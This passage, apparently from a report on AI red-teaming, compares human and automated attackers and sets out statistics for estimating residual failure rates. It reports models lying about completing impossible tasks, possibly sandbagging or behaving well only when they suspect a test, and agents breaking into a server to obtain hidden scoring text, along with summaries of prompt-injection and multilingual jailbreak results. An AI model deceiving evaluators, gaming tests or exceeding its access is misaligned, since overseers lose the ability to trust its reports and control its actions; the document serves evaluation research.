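Users chose whether to automate, and did so in only 5.2 per cent of pairs. People who can write an attack program are probably better attackers to begin with. Automated sessions were also longer, averaging 472.5 attempts compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Many of the manual failures may have come from casual visitors who soon gave up. The researchers inferred automation from users' behaviour, including very large numbers of requests, so the label partly measures persistence.

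The choice of challenge may also explain some of the gap. On one challenge, 85 per cent of users automated their attempts, and nobody who worked only by hand solved it. But automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges (often based on only a handful of users), so the choice of challenge probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The lower rate for mixed approaches doesn't show that people and programs work badly together. Someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the mixed pairs probably include many challenges on which the user was already stuck. Mulla and colleagues recommend a mixture, with people supplying the ideas and programs trying out the variations, but their data can't be used to test that advice.

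In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), people did better than an automated search across 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The people were contestants in a competition with over 500 participants. The paper also tested attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

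| Attacker | Scenarios broken, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Two other contestants who tried all 29 | Fewer than the search |

The top row compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, and the crowd succeeded if any one of them did. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved the program's result a lot. Against individuals, the program came second out of four.

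In July 2026, OpenAI reported the opposite result for its automated attacker. *GPT-Red* gives success rates of 84 per cent for the program and 13 per cent for people on scenarios from an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In the original contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. About 3.2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, or 12.8 per cent of those that contestants chose to submit for judging.

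The 13 per cent and Nasr's 100 per cent probably measure different things. OpenAI's paper says it compares average success rates, so every weak attack lowers the crowd's result. Nasr and colleagues counted only whether anyone succeeded. The average is a better guide to what one more hired tester would add, but the crowd's best result matters more for a product that thousands of strangers will attack.

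GPT-Red also had advantages over the contestants. It had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, while the contestants attacked models under random names. It could also test and revise an attack on the target many times before submitting it, which the contestants could do only by hand. The chance to test attacks matters because GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's training, only matched the human average when it had to write an attack untested, and did much better once it could try attacks out.

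Even so, the gap between 84 and 13 per cent is large, and the program in Nasr's study was much weaker than GPT-Red. Programs now look clearly better than a typical human attacker at planting malicious instructions in a known scenario. Neither study shows whether a large crowd could beat GPT-Red. OpenAI notes that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content.

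Automated testing is also cheaper than human testing once the program has been built. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by the developers of an automated system, reports 7,727 trials covering 68 goals in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Human testers are paid for their time. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid testers attacked versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, and the usual bounty was $510 for each combination of a system and a type of task. But building a strong automated attacker can cost far more than running one or paying human testers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, with about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest training runs of this kind.

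### A thorough search of an incomplete list

In all these comparisons, someone other than the testers had already decided what would count as a success. Crucible's designers hid the secrets, and the organisers of the contest that OpenAI reused wrote its 41 scenarios with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The results therefore measure how thoroughly people and programs search a list of harms, but not whether the list is complete.

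Suppose the hospital's supplier lists three failures to test for: wrong doses, invented drug names and leaked patient records. A program can test for each of these a million times. But if many patients on one ward take a herbal remedy that interacts with a common blood thinner, and nobody put such remedies on the list, those tests won't reveal the problem. A nurse from that ward might quickly think to check for it.

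Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system. He argues that a list of harms reflects the languages, laws and institutions its writers know, which today mostly means English and US and British law. He also argues that a test built from the list rarely reveals harms the list omits, and that a more thorough automated search of the list can't reveal that an entry is missing, because noticing this usually takes familiarity with the place where the harm occurs.

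He supports the argument with cases from older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed frauds against bank cash machines and found that almost all of them exploited mistakes in implementation, deployment or human procedure. Researchers later showed that they could recover secret keys by timing a device or measuring the current it drew, weaknesses that studying the mathematics alone would not have revealed.

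Pulse oximeters are a closer parallel to the hospital example. They estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but a 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. Other researchers had documented this one 15 years earlier without prompting a fix.

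The analogies support the first two steps better than they support Gaikwad's conclusion that the remedy has to come from outside the original community. The papers he cites on timing attacks and on attacks that provoke hardware errors appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of cryptography's leading conferences. They examined something other cryptographers had ignored, but they came from within the field.

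### Gaikwad's test

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment in which a program translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent all the versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and another model judged the replies.

| Requests | Unsafe replies in English | Unsafe replies in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
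| Direct | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 |
| With added context | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 |
| Total | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 |

He reports that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 times (p = 0.0013). That calculation treats the 375 replies as separate cases, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. The difference still looks real when each language is compared with English request by request, which avoids this problem. Even in Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe replies, a split of five to none would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

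The judge is a more serious weakness. If it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of harmless replies in the other languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole difference. Nobody who speaks the languages checked its decisions, and UbuntuGuard found that safety-filter models are less accurate outside English. Gaikwad acknowledges that he can't separate the model's failures from errors in translation and judging, and describes the experiment as an existence proof. He thinks fully localised requests would reveal more failures than machine translations do.

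Even if the unsafe replies are real, they don't show that a kind of harm was missing from the list, since every request came from HarmBench. Gaikwad's own contribution was the decision to test in Yoruba. Programs did nearly all the remaining work, which took about two hours on a laptop. Programs also did nearly all the work in MM-ART, the automated multilingual attacker he cites in support. Both examples suggest that who chooses the languages and users matters more than whether a person or a program types the questions.

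### Can a program add to the list?

Taken strictly, Gaikwad's claim is close to true by definition, because a program that is only allowed to search a fixed list will not extend it. But a developer can ask a program for a longer list. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a model that brainstorms goals for attackers, such as examples of illicit advice. The researchers had already named illicit advice as the topic, however, so the model supplied examples within that category and did not add a new one.

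Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, came closer to testing the claim. They gave language models descriptions of AI technologies and asked what harm each might do. Models they had trained on press coverage of AI from 266 news sites in 30 countries identified some categories of harm that GPT-4 and a small instruction-following model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, both missed. One of the trained models, also small, made suggestions about as good as GPT-4's.

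Models can therefore propose harms that another model's list leaves out, which counts against the strict claim. But the improvement came from new material about the world, so the result also fits Gaikwad's view that knowledge of other settings is what's missing. The press coverage also had gaps, since all the articles were in English and ten countries supplied 84 per cent of them. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which may well produce fuller lists.

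A program can also find and describe failures that nobody predicted. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started with 14 tasks from existing benchmarks. Its program built new tasks from these, ran AI agents on them and looked for the cause of each failure. It then changed the setting to see whether the same mistake came back. It turned 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions of ways to fail, such as planning an action and never taking it. Human annotators accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions they checked.

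Nobody had to supply those 536 descriptions in advance. But there is about one for every two failures, so many are probably narrow variants. Every task also came with a checker for whether the agent had succeeded, and a hospital has no such checker for a harm it hasn't thought of. In OpenAI's July incident, for example, the scorer did not check how the agents got the hidden text, so it could not detect the break-in at Hugging Face.

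Programs can find new methods of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their automated search, but an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. Another research group discovered it at about the same time. However, a new way to steal data is not a new kind of harm, and data theft was already one of GPT-Red's goals.

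After release, developers can also learn about harms they missed from complaints and reported incidents. Gaikwad accepts that this helps. He points out that an earlier study got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time in 2023, compared with 9 per cent in his own test, although the two used different models and methods. But he objects that faster repairs don't help people whose reports never arrive. Incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so a harm in rural Bihar is less likely to reach them than one in Boston.

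He says he would be wrong if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local testers do, if missed harms were spread randomly across languages, or if incident reports covered all languages equally well. The first result would be the most informative because it would compare programs with people at completing a list, whereas the comparisons described above all measured searching.

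### Dividing the work

Most proposals for combining people and programs have people choose what to test and programs run the repeated tests. Gaikwad wants developers to report separately how efficiently they searched for the listed kinds of harm and how quickly they discovered unlisted ones. He also wants every benchmark to come with a statement of which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out, and he wants regular funding for evaluators outside the developers' own countries.

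Public contests could help lengthen the list if their organisers keep changing the scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its prompt-injection contest several times in 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round. Contestants still attack what the organisers choose, so new ideas have to come from whoever designs the scenarios.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, worked out a more detailed division and tested part of it. They sort the work into three modes:

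- Augmented work, in which a program makes a proposal and a person decides, covers inventing attacks, spotting failures and writing reports.
- Reserved work, which people do without help, covers reading the target's replies, choosing what to do next and deciding which findings matter.
- Automated work covers only the grouping of finished reports.

In the test, 71 students attacked a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with the programs' help and 12 minutes without it.

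| Average per student | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure targeted | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Help from the programs more than tripled the students' success rate and widened the range of methods they used. It hardly changed which types of failure they looked for, and that small difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even without help, the students as a group covered all eight types on the researchers' list. Because the list was fixed in advance, the experiment could not have shown whether the programs helped anyone think of a type outside it.

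The study showed that keeping a person in charge of a decision doesn't guarantee that the person makes it. Students submitted 150 of 160 machine-written reports without changing a word. The program that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. When it flagged an exchange, students chose the same category as the program 96 per cent of the time. Some students complained that the program flagged harmless replies, so this agreement may not mean that it was right. Six students also said that its suggested attacks had influenced their ideas.

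These were mostly beginners in a short class exercise, and a pharmacist with a professional duty to patients might check more carefully. The helper programs and the target also ran on models from the same family, Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. As a simple precaution, testers could write down their own ideas and verdicts before they see the program's. At the hospital, nurses and pharmacists could first list their concerns, a program could generate thousands of variations, and a pharmacist could judge a sample without seeing the automated scores.

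### The three variants compared

The table draws on evidence from this and earlier sections. Cells marked "data" rest on measurements, interviews or documented cases, and cells marked "argument" rest on reasoning. The contrast between the last two columns is the least certain part, because the studies above compare people with programs, and none compares a developer's own team with an independent one on the same system. The columns can also overlap, since GPT-Red is both automated and internal.

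| | Automated | Internal team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually a programming interface; sometimes the target's full record or weights (data) | Unreleased versions and the engineers who built them (data) | Public products, or whatever the developer grants (data) |
| Breadth | Thousands of trials in hours, on a list somebody supplies (data) | Limited by staff and by the company's priorities (argument) | Large in contests, with 271,588 attempts in one, but on scenarios the organisers set (data) |
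| Depth | High for a fixed goal with repeated tries; GPT-Red reached 84% (data) | Can trace a fault to its cause and retest the repair (data) | Contestants together broke all 29 scenarios in one study (data); small teams depend on time and access (argument) |
| Novelty | Sometimes finds new methods (data); less likely to notice a missing kind of harm (argument) | Inside knowledge suggests weak points but can narrow the search (argument) | Different backgrounds should reveal missing harms (argument) |
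| Cost | Low per trial, but training a strong attacker can be very expensive (data) | Salaries or bounties, such as $510 per combination of system and task (data) | $40,000 in prizes for one contest (data); perhaps $300,000 or more for a limited audit (argument) |
| Typical findings | Working variations on known attacks; small differences that need large samples (data) | Faults in the whole product, such as an outdated software component (data) | Weaknesses that several developers' models share; errors that take medical or local knowledge to spot (data) |
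| Typical blind spots | Failures its judge can't recognise (data); harms absent from its list (argument) | Faults that surface too late to fix cheaply, or that testers assume others have checked (data) | Unreleased versions and internal safeguards, unless the developer opens them (argument) |

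## What test results say about the true failure rate

Any of these teams may find no failures. Suppose the hospital's supplier fixes the chatbot's confusion between pounds and kilograms, then asks it 520 new questions about doses and gets a safe answer to every one. The chatbot could still give one dangerous answer per thousand questions, because a system that fails that often has a 59 per cent chance of answering all 520 safely.

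### The rule of three

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. If p is the true failure rate and the n questions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 520 clean answers it gives 3/520, or 0.58 per cent. The exact solution is 0.57 per cent, about one in 174.

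A chatbot with a failure rate above 0.57 per cent would fail at least one of the 520 questions at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that this chatbot's rate is below 0.57 per cent also depends on how likely each rate seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent. The true rate may be far lower than 0.57 per cent, which is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

If the supplier had decided in advance to allow at most one dangerous answer per thousand questions, it would need 2,995 clean answers to bring the bound that low. A single failure among the 520 answers would raise the bound to about 0.9 per cent. If the pharmacist judging the answers catches only 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the bound after a clean test must be divided by 0.9, which raises it from 0.57 to 0.64 per cent.

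### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, a worrying one and an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the worrying rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

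The new odds that the system has the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is not evidence for either rate. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one because claimed improvements of about 50 per cent are common in safety reports. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The fourth column assumes that both rates seemed equally likely before the test.

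| Worrying rate | Chance that a system with this rate passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate after a pass | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

A few hundred prompts are therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 per cent and almost no evidence against one in 10,000. Kaur offers this partly to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Comparing a rate with half of itself makes the test look somewhat weak. Comparing it with a system that never fails improves the ratio for one in 1,000 from 0.77 to 0.59, but the ratio for one in 10,000 is still 0.95.

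A single failure can raise or lower the odds of the higher of two candidate failure rates, depending on what those rates are. If they are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 520 prompts should produce about five failures or about three, so exactly one failure is evidence for the lower rate. If they are 1 and 0.5 in 10,000, exactly one failure in 520 prompts almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. No number of clean answers can prove that a system cannot fail.

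Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and simple. It assumes that the trials are approximately independent and share one failure rate, and that the rule for scoring them stays fixed. The failure rates in Kaur's examples are also assumed rather than measured for any model.

Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials for a feasible test is another assumption. If the worrying rate is below about one in 72,000, that many clean trials would not halve its odds. The inputs would also have to be independent, which is much harder to achieve than volume. Judged by volume alone, the limit may look low, since the automated system that Wei and colleagues built could send and score 100,000 inputs in about 14 hours.

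### What counts as one trial

When an expert sends a chatbot 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The messages all follow from the same opening idea and may all fail for the same reason. If none succeeds, treating them as 100 independent trials gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance that a message succeeds. Treating them as one trial gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds. Five campaigns without a success, each by a different person starting from scratch, lower that bound to 45 per cent.

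OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak for malicious hacking requests took six hours of expert work to develop. A team that stopped after five hours could have reported many failed attempts and no successes.

One campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a single clean campaign is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide that much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 0.67. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a method informative unless the method succeeds much less often against acceptable systems. (These percentages are Kaur's illustrations,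 not measurements.)

Fixed prompts can also depend on each other. Testers often write a few templates and reword each one many times, and a chatbot that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly. If a run produces no failures, every result is the same, so testers can't estimate ρ from it and must take it from earlier runs that did produce failures.

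For its 2023 Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one reply worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts. The failure rate per reply, which is what users experience, can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled replies were bad. Kaur examined nine public reports by developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to work out the correlation.

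### Positive controls

The hospital's supplier could measure the 90 per cent in the campaign example with a positive control, which is a system known to have the fault. It could make a copy of the chatbot that sometimes reads pounds as kilograms and give it to ten testers without telling them which copy they have. If none of them finds the planted fault, a clean result on the real chatbot is very weak evidence that the fault is absent.

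If nine of the ten campaigns find the fault, the detection rate is probably high, but ten campaigns are too few to measure it precisely, and the 95 per cent lower bound is about 61 per cent. At 61 per cent, the likelihood ratio of one clean campaign is 0.44, compared with 0.11 at 90 per cent. The supplier also needs to know how often testers report the fault in a chatbot that doesn't have it, which Kaur considers even harder to measure.

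A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, in which case the control overstates the testers' ability. Developers often build models with known faults for other research, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often their red teams detect them.

### Estimating how many failures remain

A bound on the failure rate doesn't show how many different faults are left. Ecologists counting fish in a lake face a similar problem. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two red teams.

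Suppose team A finds 40 distinct failures in the chatbot and team B, working separately, finds 30. Twelve failures are on both lists. Team B therefore found 12/40, or 30 per cent, of the failures that team A found. If team B also found 30 per cent of all the failures, the total is 30/0.3:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

One team found 40 failures and the other found 30, with 12 found by both, so together they found 58 distinct failures. That leaves 42 unseen out of an estimated total of 100. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, puts the total at 97, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 65 to 129. The number of unseen failures could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 71.

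The result also depends on which failures the testers count as the same. If they miss four of the 12 matches because the two teams described them differently, the overlap is 8 and the estimated total rises to 150.

A bigger problem is that teams often think alike. Suppose the chatbot has 100 faults, of which 50 are easy for people with a security background to spot and 50 would occur only to a nurse. Both teams consist of security specialists, so all their findings come from the first 50. If one team finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, about 24 will overlap by chance (40 × 30/50). The formula then gives a total of 50 faults (40 × 30/24), so the teams conclude that they have missed four when they have missed 54. Teams that divide the topics between them have little overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

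Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, measured an overlap of this kind between a benchmark's own scoring and an automated monitor that relied on the same labels. Across 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent, the two checks flagged 161 runs in common, compared with the 93 expected if they were independent. In the chatbot example, the same proportional increase in overlap would turn 12 shared failures into about 21 and cut the estimated total from 100 to 57.

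Testers cannot detect this error from the result alone. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied a three-list version of the method to actions missing from AI agents' logs, where the true number was known. When the logs lost records independently, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. When the loss was a fifth higher for actions that one of the three logs could not record, the interval was barely wider but contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time. Testers therefore have to judge from the teams' backgrounds and working methods whether the estimate is credible.

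Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after inspectors have read a program or its design. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as one catch and applied the method to 13 review sessions. Theodoro cites two studies as the nearest examples for AI. One estimated how complete a security audit of language models was, and the other estimated the number of labelling errors, with intervals too wide to be useful. Neither compares the findings of separate red teams on the same model, although a developer with both an internal and an outside team could easily do so.

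### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Another method needs only one team. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking German naval codes, as the Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

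Suppose the supplier sorts 1,000 chatbot replies into kinds, with safe replies as one kind and each type of failure as another. Six types of failure appear exactly once. If the supplier set aside any one reply and looked at it after the other 999, it would show a new type of failure only if it were one of those six. So the chance that the next reply shows a new type of failure is about 6 in 1,000, or 0.6 per cent.

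Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Crashes are rare, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the software's code. In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the estimated chance of finding one was at most 7 in a million too. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

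A related formula estimates the total number of paths from the number seen once and the number seen twice. Applied to Böhme's figures, it gives a total of about 6,400 using the first 12 hours of data and about 5,200 using the first 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 after a week, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. Both kinds of estimate apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate.

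In software testing, "residual risk" often means the chance that the next test input triggers a fault nobody has found, which is much narrower than its meaning in device law. Later research found that Good–Turing can misjudge this chance in either direction:

- Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs which ones to try next. The chance of finding a particular error rises as such a fuzzer learns, so standard estimates are far too low. An engineer who trusts them might need a test many times longer to reach the intended level of risk.
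- Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Good–Turing can also be far too high, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once. In their example, the estimated "probability" jumps to 10.21 after the hundredth input. They count each input with something unique in it only once, which gives a plausible 0.03.

Both problems would arise in AI red-teaming. Most automated attackers learn from earlier replies, and one long conversation can expose several new failures. Researchers have used estimators of this family to measure what language models know, but not how they fail. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for example, estimates how many theorems a model could state beyond those it has already stated. A red team would also have to decide what counts as one type of failure, and a finer classification produces more types that appear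 only once.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A chatbot that millions of people use will receive far more questions than any team can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast the worst of those questions from a much smaller test. The method starts from each question's probability of producing the unwanted reply, which testers can measure by asking the question many times.

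The forecast relies on the logarithm of the worst question's failure probability shrinking by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. Suppose the worst of 100 dose questions fails 0.1 per cent of the time (10^−3) and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 per cent of the time (10^−2). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 questions will have an exponent of −1.33, or a failure probability of about 5 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 will fail about 13 per cent of the time. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

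The main experiments used requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 per cent across all the test sizes they tried. Some forecasts were much further off, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50, though the large errors were mostly on very small probabilities. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests.

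Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. In that experiment, 75 per cent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method that needs less, which steers the model towards harmful replies and then corrects the estimate for the steering.

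Unlike the two methods from ecology, this one has been tested directly in red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that was better more often. When one option was more than a hundred times better, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

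The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, far short of the billions that a popular chatbot receives. The requests in the test and the forecasts also came from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and the study did not examine how that affects the forecasts.

### Test inputs unlike real use

Every calculation so far applies only to the kinds of question in the test. Suppose all 520 clean answers were to questions in English, and 5 per cent of the nurses' questions are in Polish. The test gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent for the English questions and no bound for the Polish ones, which could all fail. The upper bound for the whole ward is therefore about 5.5 per cent. No number of further clean answers in English could bring it below 5 per cent, but a few hundred in Polish could.

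Kaur compared two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had sent to chatbots, to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. On a scale based on shared wording, the average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18, while their similarity to the real questions was 0.057. A comparison based on meaning gave almost the same result.

The gap between benchmark prompts and everyday questions is partly intentional, since the benchmarks are designed to imitate attacks and most users aren't attacking anything. A benchmark could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them, so nobody outside the developers can easily check.

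To test GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, OpenAI combined real conversations, with identifying details removed, with artificial ones that covered rare situations. It then selected difficult cases, and warns that the results don't represent the model's behaviour in normal use. To estimate the failure rate in normal use, a developer would also need a random sample of conversations or a record of how often each kind of case occurs.

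### Models that recognise a test

Even realistic questions can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Apollo Research checked whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In the scenario, according to OpenAI, high scores might lead the developers to remove the model's abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly in one test and all of them in two others.

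This result is harder to interpret because the model often appeared to suspect that its alignment was being tested. Its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of this suspicion in 52 per cent of the samples from the first test, and in some samples it even named the type of test. When Apollo removed the incentive to do badly, no samples contained signs that strong, so the incentive itself probably made the model suspect a test.

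The 52 per cent applies to that one test. Across Apollo's whole set of tests, the figure was 22.1 per cent, up from 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4.

Apollo's results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag under these conditions. The model made so few mistakes that, if every sample counts equally, its error rate was at most about 0.8 per cent even among the samples without clear signs of suspicion. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so those samples don't show how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real. The 52 per cent figure also doesn't show that suspicion caused the good scores.

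A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't hide every fault, either. In the same round of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

A model that shows less suspicion of being tested may still be aware of the tests. Apollo Research measured less of this suspicion in a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned in a statement quoted by Forkast that the awareness might only have become "less visible to evaluators". Apollo's *Scheming research* page reports the highest rate of test awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. It also says that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, says that the model's strong awareness of the tests was one reason.

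Under Kaur's formula, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe systems can recognise tests and behave well in them. In the earlier example, a campaign exposed 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so a clean result had a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If unsafe systems recognise half of the campaigns and behave well in those, the detection rate falls to 45 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.61. If they recognise every campaign, the ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a clean result becomes slight evidence that the system is unsafe. After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

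## From findings to a residual-risk estimate

A red team gives the developer a list of failures, but whoever approves the product needs to know how much harm to expect after the fixes. For example, if a tester reports that the hospital chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, which more than doubles a child's dose, the supplier has to fix the fault and then estimate how much harm it is still likely to cause.

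### From the report to the fix

The supplier repeats the question to reproduce the failure, then tries variants of the question. If the variants fail for the same reason, the supplier records all the failures as one fault. The variants show which real questions can trigger the fault, in this case any that require calculating a dose from the patient's weight.

Pharmacists rate the severity of each error. A doubled dose of a mild painkiller may cause only nausea, while a doubled dose of morphine can stop a child from breathing. They rate severity separately from frequency because a fix usually makes an error rarer without making it milder.

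The supplier also needs to know how often real users ask such questions. It can't estimate this from the red team's questions, because the testers chose them to provoke failures. Suppose a pharmacist reads a random sample of 5,000 conversations from a pilot at the hospital. If users ask for a weight-based dose in 100 of them, the share is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent.

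The engineers then change the chatbot so that it asks for the unit before it calculates anything.

### Why the reported prompts make a poor retest

Resending only the prompts that failed can show an improvement even if nobody has fixed anything. Suppose each of 200 questions has a 7 per cent chance of a wrong answer every time someone asks it. The first round produces about 14 failures. If the testers send those 14 questions to the unchanged chatbot again, about one will fail. Failures drop by 93 per cent because the testers selected questions that had failed by chance, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the drop is usually smaller, but the effect exaggerates the improvement in any retest of this kind.

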